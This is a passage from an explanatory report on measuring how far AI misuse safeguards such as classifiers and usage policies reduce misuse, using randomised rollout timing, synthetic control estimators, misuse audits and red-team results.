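# Randomised Timing of AI Safeguard Rollouts and Synthetic Control Estimates of Misuse Reduction

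## How a safeguard's effect can be estimated from a rollout

Randomised rollout timing is a way to measure how much a safeguard reduces misuse of an AI system. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a usage policy that the company enforces. Companies can switch a safeguard on in some regions or products before others. If they choose the order at random, analysts can compare the regions or products that have the safeguard with those that don't have it yet. One method for this is synthetic control, which compares a region or product that has the safeguard with a weighted average of those without it. The weights are chosen so that the average closely matches past misuse in that region or product.

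### Safeguards and deployments

A misuse classifier is a small AI system that checks the inputs and outputs of a larger model. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) look for potentially harmful cybersecurity requests during a conversation. When they find one, they stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, and the request goes to a less capable model. They miss some harmful requests, and Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so that they also block some that are probably harmless. The rate at which classifiers block harmless requests varies a lot between systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of real traffic for a different set of classifiers.

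Besides blocking, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists ending the session, passing the conversation to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police. An enforced usage policy applies to people more than to single requests. The company sets rules for customers, checks their identity or activity, and restricts or removes those who break the rules.

A company can switch on deployment-level safeguards in one place and not another. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) puts monitoring and access control in this category, separate from changes to a model's training. Refusals trained into a model are present wherever it is used, but a classifier runs alongside the model, so engineers can attach it to one product and leave it off another. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the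 general release, has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners. A company can also vary the dates. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it started with its own platforms, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to follow. That rollout restored a model and its order was not randomised, but a company could stagger a safeguard in the same way.

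A deployment is a region, product or region-product pair where the company can switch the safeguard on separately. Its start date is the period in which the safeguard first becomes active there. In a staggered rollout, the deployments have different start dates, and the safeguard stays on once switched on.

### The missing outcome

The data form a panel, a grid with one row per deployment and one column per week. Each cell holds a misuse rate, which is the amount of confirmed misuse per fixed number of requests or accounts. (What should count as confirmed misuse is itself a hard question.) The cells must hold rates because deployments differ hugely in size. Abadie (2020) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a weighted average whose weights sum to one makes sense only for quantities that do not scale with size or have been corrected for it.

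Each deployment $i$ has two potential outcomes in week $t$. One is the misuse rate it would have with the safeguard, $Y_{it}(1)$, and the other is the rate it would have without, $Y_{it}(0)$. The effect of the safeguard is the difference:

$$\tau_{it} = Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0)$$

A negative effect means less misuse. Nobody can compute the effect directly, because a deployment in a given week either has the safeguard or lacks it. Once the safeguard is on, the logs record $Y_{it}(1)$, and the difficulty is estimating $Y_{it}(0)$. The effect has a week subscript because it may build up or fade, for instance as misusers learn to evade a classifier.

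The analyst also has to specify the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. "The effect of the classifier" could mean its effect in the one deployment that received it or its average effect over all deployments. *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods* (Bottmer, Imbens and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the effect in the treated unit. One advantage of this choice is that the analyst doesn't have to consider what the treatment would have done elsewhere.

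### Four estimates from one set of numbers

The misuse rates below are invented and are per 100,000 requests. The company switches on a classifier in deployment A at the start of week 4. In the same week, a new trick for getting round the model's trained refusals spreads online, and misuse rises everywhere.

| Deployment | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (classifier on in week 4) | 30 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
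| B | 20 | 24 | 22 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 48 | 44 | 60 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

Because this example is invented, we can specify that A's rate in week 4 would have been 45 without the classifier, a number that no real log contains. The true effect is therefore 27 − 45 = −18.

A **before-after comparison** uses only A's data. A's misuse rate averaged 33 over the first three weeks and was 27 in week 4, so the estimated effect is −6. This estimate combines the classifier's effect, which lowered misuse, with that of the new trick, which raised it. Abadie thinks single-unit time series work for short-term effects when those effects are large, but that other shocks make them unreliable over longer periods.

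**Difference in means** compares A with the other three deployments in week 4 alone. A had 27 and the others averaged 34, so the estimate is 27 − 34 = −7. The trick no longer biases the estimate, since all four deployments faced it. But A already had more misuse than the others before the rollout (33 against an average of 25), so the estimate misses more than half of the effect.

**Difference-in-differences** compares changes. A fell by 6 from its earlier average while the others rose by 9 on average, so the estimate is −6 − 9 = −15. This is much closer. It would be exactly right if A, left alone, had risen by as many points as the others did on average. In fact the deployments with more misuse rose by more points: D by 3, B by 8, C by 16. A would have risen by 12. (Comparing percentage changes would nearly fix this, because every rate rose by about a third. An analyst with real data does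 not know beforehand which scale is the right one.)

**Synthetic control** uses a weighted average of B, C and D that matches A's past rates as closely as possible. Half of B plus half of C gives 30, 36 and 33, which matches A exactly, so D gets no weight. In week 4 the same average is 45. Subtracting it from A's actual rate that week gives an estimated effect of −18.

That perfect score is an artefact of the example, in which A is an exact blend of B and C in every week, including the one nobody sees. What the method does in general is easier to see from the formula. Call the treated deployment 1 and the untreated ones, the donors, 2 to $J+1$. With $T_0$ weeks of data before the start date, the weights are

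$$(\hat w_2,\dots,\hat w_{J+1}) = \arg\min_{w}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1,$$

and the estimate for a later week $t$ is

$$\hat\tau_{1t} = Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}\hat w_j Y_{jt}.$$

This method uses the weighted average of donors that has the smallest squared error before the rollout, and keeps the same weights afterwards. The original method can also match on other characteristics of each unit, with a constant that sets how much each characteristic counts.

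The two constraints prevent extrapolation by keeping the synthetic control inside the range of the donors, but they also make some deployments impossible to match. Suppose the company had switched the classifier on in C. No average of A, B and D can reach C's rates, and the best fit puts all the weight on A. The synthetic control's rate in week 4 would then be 45, while C's untreated rate is 60, so the estimate would be off by 15. Readers can at least see when the fit before the rollout is poor. They can also see the weights, so anyone who thinks region B is nothing like region A can check how much the estimate depends on B.

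Bottmer and colleagues treat difference in means, difference-in-differences and synthetic control as members of one family. Each takes the treated outcome and subtracts a constant $a$ and a weighted average of the donors:

$$\hat\tau_{1t} = Y_{1t} - a - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}$$

Difference in means sets $a = 0$ and gives every donor the weight $1/J$. Difference-in-differences keeps the equal weights but sets $a$ to the average past gap, which is 8 in the example. Synthetic control sets $a = 0$ and fits the weights to past data.

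Bottmer and colleagues tested the estimators on 40 years of US wage data. They pretended that each state in turn had received a treatment with no effect, and recorded how far each estimate was from zero. With 50 states, the root-mean-square error for log wages was 0.105 for difference in means, 0.063 for difference-in-differences and 0.051 for synthetic control. With only five states, difference-in-differences had the smallest error at 0.055, followed by synthetic control at 0.079 and difference in means at 0.144. Difference-in-differences may therefore also be more accurate for a company with only five deployments. The wage results may not carry over to misuse, though, because state wages move together and change slowly. Misuse rates may be much more erratic, and synthetic control helps only to the extent that deployments move together.

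Synthetic control comes from economics. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, and Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller developed it in a 2010 study of Proposition 99, California's 1988 tobacco-control law. Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* reproduces their figures for per-capita cigarette sales in 1988, which were 90.1 in California, 91.6 in the synthetic California and 114.2 in the plain average of the 38 control states.

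### Design, model and the meaning of "unbiased"

An analyst has to justify an estimate of the missing 45. Cunningham describes two broad strategies for doing so, modelling how the outcomes arise or modelling how units came to receive the treatment.

Model-based inference relies on assumptions about the outcomes, such as that A's rate would have risen by as many points as the others'. Work on synthetic control usually assumes a factor model, in which each deployment's rate is the sum of shared shocks, each multiplied by that deployment's sensitivity to it, plus noise. Such assumptions may be reasonable, but no one can test them directly because they concern the misuse that would have occurred without the safeguard.

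In design-based inference, the analyst assumes nothing about how misuse evolves. The potential outcomes are fixed numbers, mostly unknown, and all the randomness comes from the lottery that assigned the safeguard. In the example, the week-4 rates without a classifier are 45, 30, 60 and 12, whichever deployment the lottery picks. The company ran the lottery, so it knows the probabilities and can publish them. The method only works if there was a real lottery. If managers chose A because misuse there was climbing, the analyst would have to model outcomes instead.

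An estimator is unbiased in the design-based sense if its error averages to zero over all the assignments the lottery could have produced. Suppose the lottery gives each of the four deployments a one-in-four chance of getting the classifier in week 4. The error can then be calculated for each possible draw. These errors do not depend on how well the classifier works, because its effect changes the estimate and the estimand by the same amount.

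| Deployment drawn | Its week-4 rate without the classifier | Average of the other three | Error, difference in means | Error, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 34 | +11 | +3 |
| B | 30 | 39 | −9 | −2.3 |
| C | 60 | 29 | +31 | +8.3 |
| D | 12 | 45 | −33 | −9 |

Both columns of errors sum to zero, so both estimators are unbiased, but difference in means is still useless here. If the lottery draws C and the classifier cuts misuse by 18, the estimate is +13, and the company concludes that its safeguard increased misuse. If the lottery draws D and the classifier removes 5 of D's 12 cases, the estimate is −38, a reduction more than three times as large as D's total misuse.

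Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, distinguish between unbiased and precise estimators. An unbiased estimator is right on average over endless repetitions of the lottery with the same subjects, but any one estimate may be off by any amount. A precise estimator usually gives estimates close to the truth. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out that the result of a single study may be wrong but is, strictly speaking, neither biased nor unbiased, because bias is a property of the procedure.

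Because a company randomises its rollout only once, it can't rely on errors averaging out over repeated randomisations. For this reason, Abadie and Zhao (2026), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, prefer to choose the treated units deliberately when only one or a few large units can receive the treatment. This objection is strong against a plain difference in means with four deployments. It weakens as the number of randomised deployments grows and as the estimator makes better use of past data. For example, subtracting each deployment's earlier average reduces the largest error in the table from 33 to 9. Standard synthetic control also uses past data, but Bottmer and colleagues showed that it is generally biased under this kind of randomisation, and they propose a modified version that is unbiased.

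The estimate is also unbiased only if people keep to the randomly drawn start dates. If an engineer sees a spike in misuse in region B and brings its start date forward, the timing depends on the outcome again.

### Why not randomise individual users?

Technology companies test most product changes by splitting users at random, and they could test a misuse classifier the same way, by applying it to a random half of the accounts in every region. This design is attractive because a company with a dozen deployments may have tens of millions of accounts, and the chance imbalances that undermine the four-deployment example tend to shrink as the sample grows.

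Misuse is rare, so the test needs many accounts, which a large provider has. Suppose 20 accounts in 100,000 misuse the model in a given week and the classifier cuts this by 30%. With 50,000 accounts in each group, the expected counts are 10 and 7. If accounts act independently, the standard error of the difference is about 4, so a difference of 3 can't be distinguished from chance. With five million accounts in each group, the expected counts are 1,000 and 700, and the standard error is about 41, so the difference is more than seven standard errors. A rollout across a dozen regions will be far less precise.

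The assumption that accounts act independently may not hold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can get past classifiers of this kind by splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Someone with ten accounts in a user-level test will probably have some in each group and will soon notice which ones still work.

Suppose each group would see 100 successful harmful requests a week without the classifier. The classifier stops 60 of them in its group, and the senders repeat those 60 from accounts in the other group. The group with the classifier then has 40 successful requests and the other has 160, an apparent cut of 75%. Total misuse is still 200, so the classifier has prevented nothing during the test. After a full launch, senders would have no unprotected accounts to use, and the cut might be 60%. The test's figure of 75% measures neither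 the zero reduction during the test nor the reduction after a full launch.

Economists call this interference, meaning that one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. Abadie and Zhao give the example of a ride-sharing company that tests higher pay on half the drivers in a city. The better-paid drivers work longer hours and take trips from the rest, so the comparison overstates the effect of the pay rise. Paying drivers differently for the same job also looks unfair. Abadie and Zhao propose treating whole cities instead. *Synthetic Design* (Doudchenko et al., 2021) also gives interference as a reason to experiment on large units, and adds that sometimes no smaller units are available. Television advertisers, for example, can target only whole media markets.

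Both reasons carry over to safeguards. Evasion methods spread from person to person. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) includes, as one of four criteria, how easily people can get hold of the technique, with the top score for one already widely known online. A classifier that covers 1% of accounts gives hardly anyone a reason to look for a bypass or post one, so it may perform very well in the test but worse a month after launch. If the classifier covers an entire region, the people there who trade such methods all encounter it at the same time, which is closer to what would happen in a full launch.

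Some measures, such as geographic restrictions and published usage policies, cannot be applied to only half the accounts. A usage policy works partly through what people believe the company will do to them, and everyone reads the same policy. A rule that concerns only some people can also end up applying to everyone. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

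Applying a safeguard to whole deployments reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. Misusers can escape a treated region by making their connection appear to come from another country, or switch to an untreated product with similar capabilities. But both are harder than switching to a second account, so fewer people will do either.

The user-level test is still the better choice for many questions. False refusals are the clearest case, because whether a classifier refuses a chemistry student depends on that student's request and hardly at all on anyone else's account. Splitting by user therefore gives a quick and precise answer. It also works for casual misuse by people who have one account and give up when the model refuses, and it makes sense when the company has only three or four deployments, which are too few to learn much from even if the rollout order is properly randomised. A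 compromise is to group accounts that share a payment card, a device or an employer and randomise the groups. This works for careless misusers, but professionals make sure their accounts share nothing the company can see. If professionals cause most of the harm, the company will have to randomise whole deployments and accept the smaller sample.

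## What counts as misuse and how it is measured

A company that randomises whole deployments has few of them, so the estimate depends heavily on each misuse rate in the panel. To measure each rate, the company has to decide which requests count as misuse and then find them among millions of others.

Misuse is hard to identify because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited use (such as writing ransomware), high-risk dual use (developing exploits), low-risk dual use (scanning public systems) and benign use (debugging). Security testers develop exploits with their clients' permission, but a conversation log may not show whether a client agreed. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, and they don't cover fraud that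 involves no hacking. A count of blocks therefore includes a lot of legitimate work and leaves out some crime. The company needs its own written definition of misuse, fixed before the first start date so that managers who have seen early results can't choose a definition that makes the safeguard look more effective.

### Attempts, answers, accounts and harm

Even with a fixed definition of misuse, a misuse rate can count any of four things. An attempt is a request for prohibited help, whether or not it succeeds. A harmful answer gives that help. The accounts involved are those used for at least one attempt. Harm in the world is the damage people then do with the answers, such as by breaking into a hospital's network.

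The number of misuse attempts, the number that succeed and the resulting harm can change independently. In the invented example below, a company switches on a classifier in one region. People whose requests it blocks reword them and try again, so attempts go up. Most of the new attempts also fail, but four people each eventually get the one answer they need to break into someone's system.

| Outcome in one week | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Change |
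|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Harmful answers | 400 | 100 | −75% |
| Accounts involved | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Break-ins | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Conversely, harm can fall while the number of harmful answers stays the same. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of disguising requests to get past a classifier. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. A classifier that forces people to use such tricks may therefore make harmful answers less useful without making them rarer. A yes-or-no count would miss this, so a graded score is better. In their red-teaming (paid attempts to break the safeguards), Cunningham and colleagues had language models score each answer against a list of criteria, and counted it as harmful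 if it met at least half as many as an answer from a model without safeguards.

Counts of banned accounts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic's transparency page reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025, earlier edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Changes in the number of users, the detection methods or the reasons for bans are at least as likely an explanation as misuse falling by about a third and then doubling. The bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, and one person can lose several accounts.

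How much harm an answer does depends on what people could have done without it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer adds nothing. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring what a model adds with an uplift ratio, which is people's performance on a task with the model divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't help. A safeguard that mostly blocks answers with a ratio near 1 will prevent almost no harm, even though it greatly reduces the number of harmful answers.

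Harm matters most, but it can rarely be included in the panel data, because a victim of a break-in seldom knows whether the attacker used a chatbot, let alone in which region. For most rollouts, the best main outcome is probably the number of harmful answers per 100,000 requests, because the safeguard acts on it directly and the company can look for such answers in its own logs. Attempts at misuse are also worth tracking, since they show whether people give up or try harder.

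### Counts and rates

A safeguard can change the number of requests a deployment receives, which is the denominator of the misuse rate. Suppose a region has 10 million requests a week and 2,000 harmful answers, a rate of 20 per 100,000. A new classifier blocks some misuse but also annoys many ordinary users, who leave. Weekly requests fall to 8 million and harmful answers to 1,800. The misuse rate has risen to 22.5 per 100,000, even though the number of harmful answers has fallen by 10%.

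An analyst who looks only at the rate will conclude that the classifier increased misuse. One fix is to divide by the region's traffic before the start date, which gives 18 per 100,000 and the correct 10% fall. Growth that all regions share will then also appear in the donors. The company should estimate the safeguard's effect on total traffic separately, because losing a fifth of legitimate use is a serious drawback.

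Rates also depend on whether they count sessions or queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, while the 0.05% refusal rate for Constitutional Classifiers is a share of queries. The two numbers aren't comparable because one session can contain many queries.

Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an Opus model, which may answer some of them. If the company treats each model as a separate deployment, some harmful answers will move from Fable's row to the Opus row. Defining the deployment to include the fallback model is safer.

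### Four effects to choose from

Bottmer and colleagues define four estimands. Suppose the panel has $N$ deployments and $T$ weeks, and the safeguard is active only in deployment $i^*$ in week $t^*$. With $\tau_{it}$ as the effect in deployment $i$ and week $t$, the estimands are

$$\tau=\tau_{i^*t^*},\qquad \tau^{V}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_{it^*},\qquad \tau^{H}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_{i^*t},\qquad \tau^{POP}=\frac1{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_{it}.$$

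They call $\tau^V$ the vertical effect because it averages down a column of the panel, and $\tau^H$ the horizontal effect because it averages along a row. The values in the table come from the earlier example with deployments A to D, where the classifier cut A's week-4 rate by 40%, from 45 to 27. The table assumes that the classifier would have achieved the same 40% cut in every deployment and every week.

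| Estimand | What it covers | Effect per 100,000 requests | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | Deployment A in week 4 | −18 | Did the classifier work where we switched it on? |
| $\tau^V$ | All deployments in week 4 | −14.7 | What would it have done if we had switched it on everywhere that week? |
| $\tau^H$ | Deployment A in all weeks | −14.4 | What would A have gained from having it all along? |
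| $\tau^{POP}$ | All deployments in all weeks | −11.8 | What does it do in general? |

The four estimands give different effects for the same classifier, and the largest is 50% larger than the smallest. A company checking on a launch needs $\tau$, as does a national regulator that required the safeguard and wants to know whether it reduced misuse in that country. If the regulator wants to know how much a late start harmed its residents, it needs $\tau^H$. A company deciding whether to extend the classifier to every region needs $\tau^V$, weighted by each region's traffic because the plain average gives tiny D as much influence as C. Lawmakers considering a permanent rule for all products would need $\tau^{POP}$, though it covers only the weeks in the panel.

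Random assignment connects these quantities. If every deployment is equally likely to get the classifier in week 4, the possible values of $\tau$ are −18, −12, −24 and −4.8, which average to −14.7, the value of $\tau^V$. Bottmer and colleagues point out that when chance picks both the deployment and the period, any unbiased estimator of $\tau$ is also unbiased for $\tau^{POP}$. Such an estimator is noisier for $\tau^{POP}$ than for $\tau$, though, because chance could pick D or C. In a staggered rollout, where many deployments have the safeguard for many weeks, $\tau$ naturally extends to the average effect over all deployment-weeks with the safeguard on.

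The wider estimands require imagining the safeguard in places that never had it. This is easy for a classifier but harder for an identity check that relies on a national ID system, which some countries lack. Bottmer and colleagues also assume that only the current week's treatment affects the current week's outcome. If a safeguard takes a month to discourage people, its effect in a given week depends on how long it has been on, so the estimand has to specify that length of time.

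### Why the blocking classifier cannot be the measuring instrument

Measuring misuse with the classifier's existing labels overstates the reduction, because the labels miss any harmful request that the classifier fails to flag. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests a week that would succeed without the classifier, and it flags 60 of them. Before the start date, the classifier can run silently, without blocking anything, and count 60 harmful answers. After the start date, it blocks those 60 requests and counts no harmful answers, so the measured reduction is 100%. The true reduction is 60%, because the other 40 requests still get harmful answers.

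Counting flagged requests instead of answers doesn't solve the problem. If people learn to disguise their requests, the number of flags falls even if they make just as many attempts. Companies also retrain their classifiers, which changes the number of flags even if users do nothing differently.

A large change of this kind took place in August 2026. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it considered the model capable of giving significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fallbacks fell because the classifier had stopped blocking questions about lab results and symptoms, so an analyst who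 used them as a measure of misuse would wrongly conclude that biological misuse had almost disappeared.

The 85% figure is good evidence that far fewer harmless questions now go to the weaker model. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not report how many more of these now get through. It could have measured this by staggering the update's rollout and using a separate instrument to count harmful answers under the old and new versions.

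### How measurement error shrinks an effect

Any instrument makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless traffic that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate}).$$

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and a safeguard halves the true misuse rate from 0.1% of conversations to 0.05%. Before the safeguard, the tool flags about 0.180% of conversations, made up of 0.080% real misuse and 0.0999% false alarms. Afterwards it flags about 0.140%, made up of 0.040% real misuse and 0.09995% false alarms. The observed rate falls by 22%, even though true misuse falls by 50%. Harmless conversations are so common that even a 0.1% error rate among them produces more flags than misuse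 does, and the safeguard does not reduce these false alarms.

Absolute differences suffer much less. Subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the false alarms almost entirely:

$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true difference}.$$

In the example the multiplier is 0.799, so the tool shows a fall of 0.04 percentage points when the true fall is 0.05. The same multiplier applies to a synthetic control estimate. The donors' weights sum to one, so their weighted average contains the same constant amount of false alarms as the treated deployment, and subtracting one from the other removes it. This works only if the tool is equally accurate in every deployment and every week. A tool that detects misuse more accurately in English than in Thai will report different rates for an English-speaking region and a Thai-speaking region with the same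 amount of misuse.

Measurement error is most damaging when the safeguard itself makes the measurement tool less accurate. Suppose the classifier reduces the true misuse rate from 0.1% to 0.08%, but people disguise their requests so well that the tool's sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%. If we ignore false alarms, the measured rate falls from 0.08% to 0.032%, so the company sees a 60% reduction when the real one is 20%.

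### Audits of sampled traffic

A better approach is to measure misuse with a tool that is separate from the blocking system. Each week the company randomly samples conversations from every deployment, with or without the safeguard. The same version of a grading model scores them all throughout the study. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations without knowing which deployment they came from. To count attempts, the reviewers look only at the request, since a refusal would reveal that the safeguard was on.

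The human step removes most of the false alarms. With the error rates above, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 100 cases of misuse before the safeguard, and the tool flags 80 of them along with about 100 harmless conversations. Reading 180 conversations is an easy job. If the reviewers judge them correctly, they confirm 80 cases before and 40 after, and the 50% fall is visible again. (Counts this small are noisy, so real audits may need much larger samples.)

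Finding what the tool misses is harder. In the same sample, the 20 missed cases are spread over almost 100,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 5,000. Reviewers could read more of the conversations with middling scores and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They could also plant harmful conversations to see how many the tool catches, though this tests only the tricks they have thought of.

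The grading model should be a different kind of system from the blocking classifier, so that the same disguise doesn't get a request past both. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. They compared text classifiers, which use the text of a conversation, to a probe, a simple detector that uses the model's internal activations. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on similar data.

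Auditing single conversations also misses misuse that people spread over many sessions or accounts. Auditors can sample whole accounts and read several weeks of activity from each, but only if the company has kept the data.

### Traffic that the company does not keep

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under zero data retention, the provider's systems analyse prompts and responses and then discard them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days because sophisticated misuse can run across sessions and accounts. The change affected only organisations with zero retention, since Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer plans. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention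 difficult to accept.

To address this, Anthropic lets these customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for misuse there and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. The arrangement entered public beta in November 2026, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). OpenAI had introduced a similar policy earlier that year, according to The Stack.

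The company's reviewers can't check traffic that the company doesn't keep, and the share of such traffic may grow during a rollout study. Suppose 4 million of a region's 10 million weekly requests come from banks that hardly ever misuse the model. If the banks move to their own storage in week 5, the region's 2,000 harmful answers are divided by 6 million auditable requests instead of 10 million, and the rate rises from 20 to 33 per 100,000 with no change in anyone's behaviour. The simplest remedy is to restrict the study to traffic that the company keeps throughout, but the estimate then doesn't cover the banks, which matters if criminals use stolen bank credentials. The company could also score a random sample of the other traffic before discarding it and keep only the scores, or ask customers to run the fixed grading model and send back totals, but its reviewers couldn't remove false alarms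 under either option.

### What developers publish instead

Most published evidence on safeguards comes from tests before or alongside a launch. Cunningham and colleagues give unusually detailed results for four generations of Anthropic's classifiers against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers were offered cash bounties to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

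| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production-grade system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no technique that worked on all eight questions. This shows that the system is difficult to break, at least for these people and these questions. It is weaker evidence that the system is better than its predecessors, because 198,000 queries would have produced only one or two vulnerabilities at the two-stage cascade's rate, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests.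 Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that the bounty hunters had missed, so the result depends a lot on who does the red-teaming.

The 0.050% figure comes from a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the classifiers scored live traffic. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged, since some of the flagged queries may have been real misuse. It does not measure how much misuse went unflagged.

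None of these numbers measures how much misuse a safeguard prevented. Red-teamers send requests because someone pays them to, so their results can't show how many real users would try, give up or succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-teaming exercises end once harmful content appears and rarely include a comparison with what people could do using ordinary tools.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to bridge this gap with a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the AI model to fulfil these requests, and the developer records how long each takes. Whenever the system would have banned a red-teamer's account, the developer leaves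 the account open and adds the time a banned user would need to get a new one, which a separate team estimates. The result is $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

The developer then puts $E(r)$ into an uplift model. Expected yearly harm in scenario $s$ (no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, or one with them) is

$$R_s = a\,D\int_0^\infty p_s(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

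where $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $p_s(t)$ the chance of success after investing time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest. Safeguards enter by delaying success:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where $Q$ is the number of requests a person makes per day without safeguards. Suppose someone making five requests a day would have a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 40 days, the person reaches the same 10% only on day 60. The harm prevented depends on how many people would have given up by then. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, and the developer compares it with a risk threshold set in advance.

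This improves on a bare count of red-team hours because it shows what else the developer has to know. But $a$, $D$ and $f_T$ come from expert judgement. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it can't show whether a safeguard discourages people from trying. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose conservative versions of them. If the estimates are so cautious that they always predict disaster, they will burden companies, which will eventually ignore them.

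For the worst events, red-teaming may be the only way to measure whether a safeguard works. If an AI-assisted biological attack would happen once in ten years without a safeguard, a twelve-week rollout has about a 2% chance of containing one. The count will almost certainly be zero in both treated and untreated regions, whether the safeguard works or not. With red-teaming, the developer can get a result within weeks, without waiting for anyone to get hurt, and can repeat the test for each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm in this setting, which is another reason to act on imperfect tests.

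A rollout can still improve the inputs to such a model. Audits can count attempts at less serious misuse and record how long people keep trying after they are first blocked, and random start dates make it possible to check whether a safeguard changes either. These numbers would be a better basis for $a$ and $f_T$ than expert judgement alone. But they would come mostly from fraudsters and amateur hackers, and someone planning a biological attack may be far more persistent.

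## Why standard synthetic control is biased under random assignment, and the correction

Standard synthetic control gives a biased estimate when a lottery chooses which deployment gets the safeguard, even if the company measures every misuse rate perfectly. The bias arises because some deployments make better controls than others. A deployment whose past misuse rate is in the middle of the range resembles deployments both above and below it, so it serves as a control more often than the lottery picks it for treatment. If misuse there jumps in the rollout week, several of the possible estimates are off in the same direction. Bottmer and colleagues derived a formula for this bias and found a constraint on the weights that removes it. Their main results cover the case where one deployment, chosen with equal probability, has the safeguard for one week.

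### A lottery among three deployments

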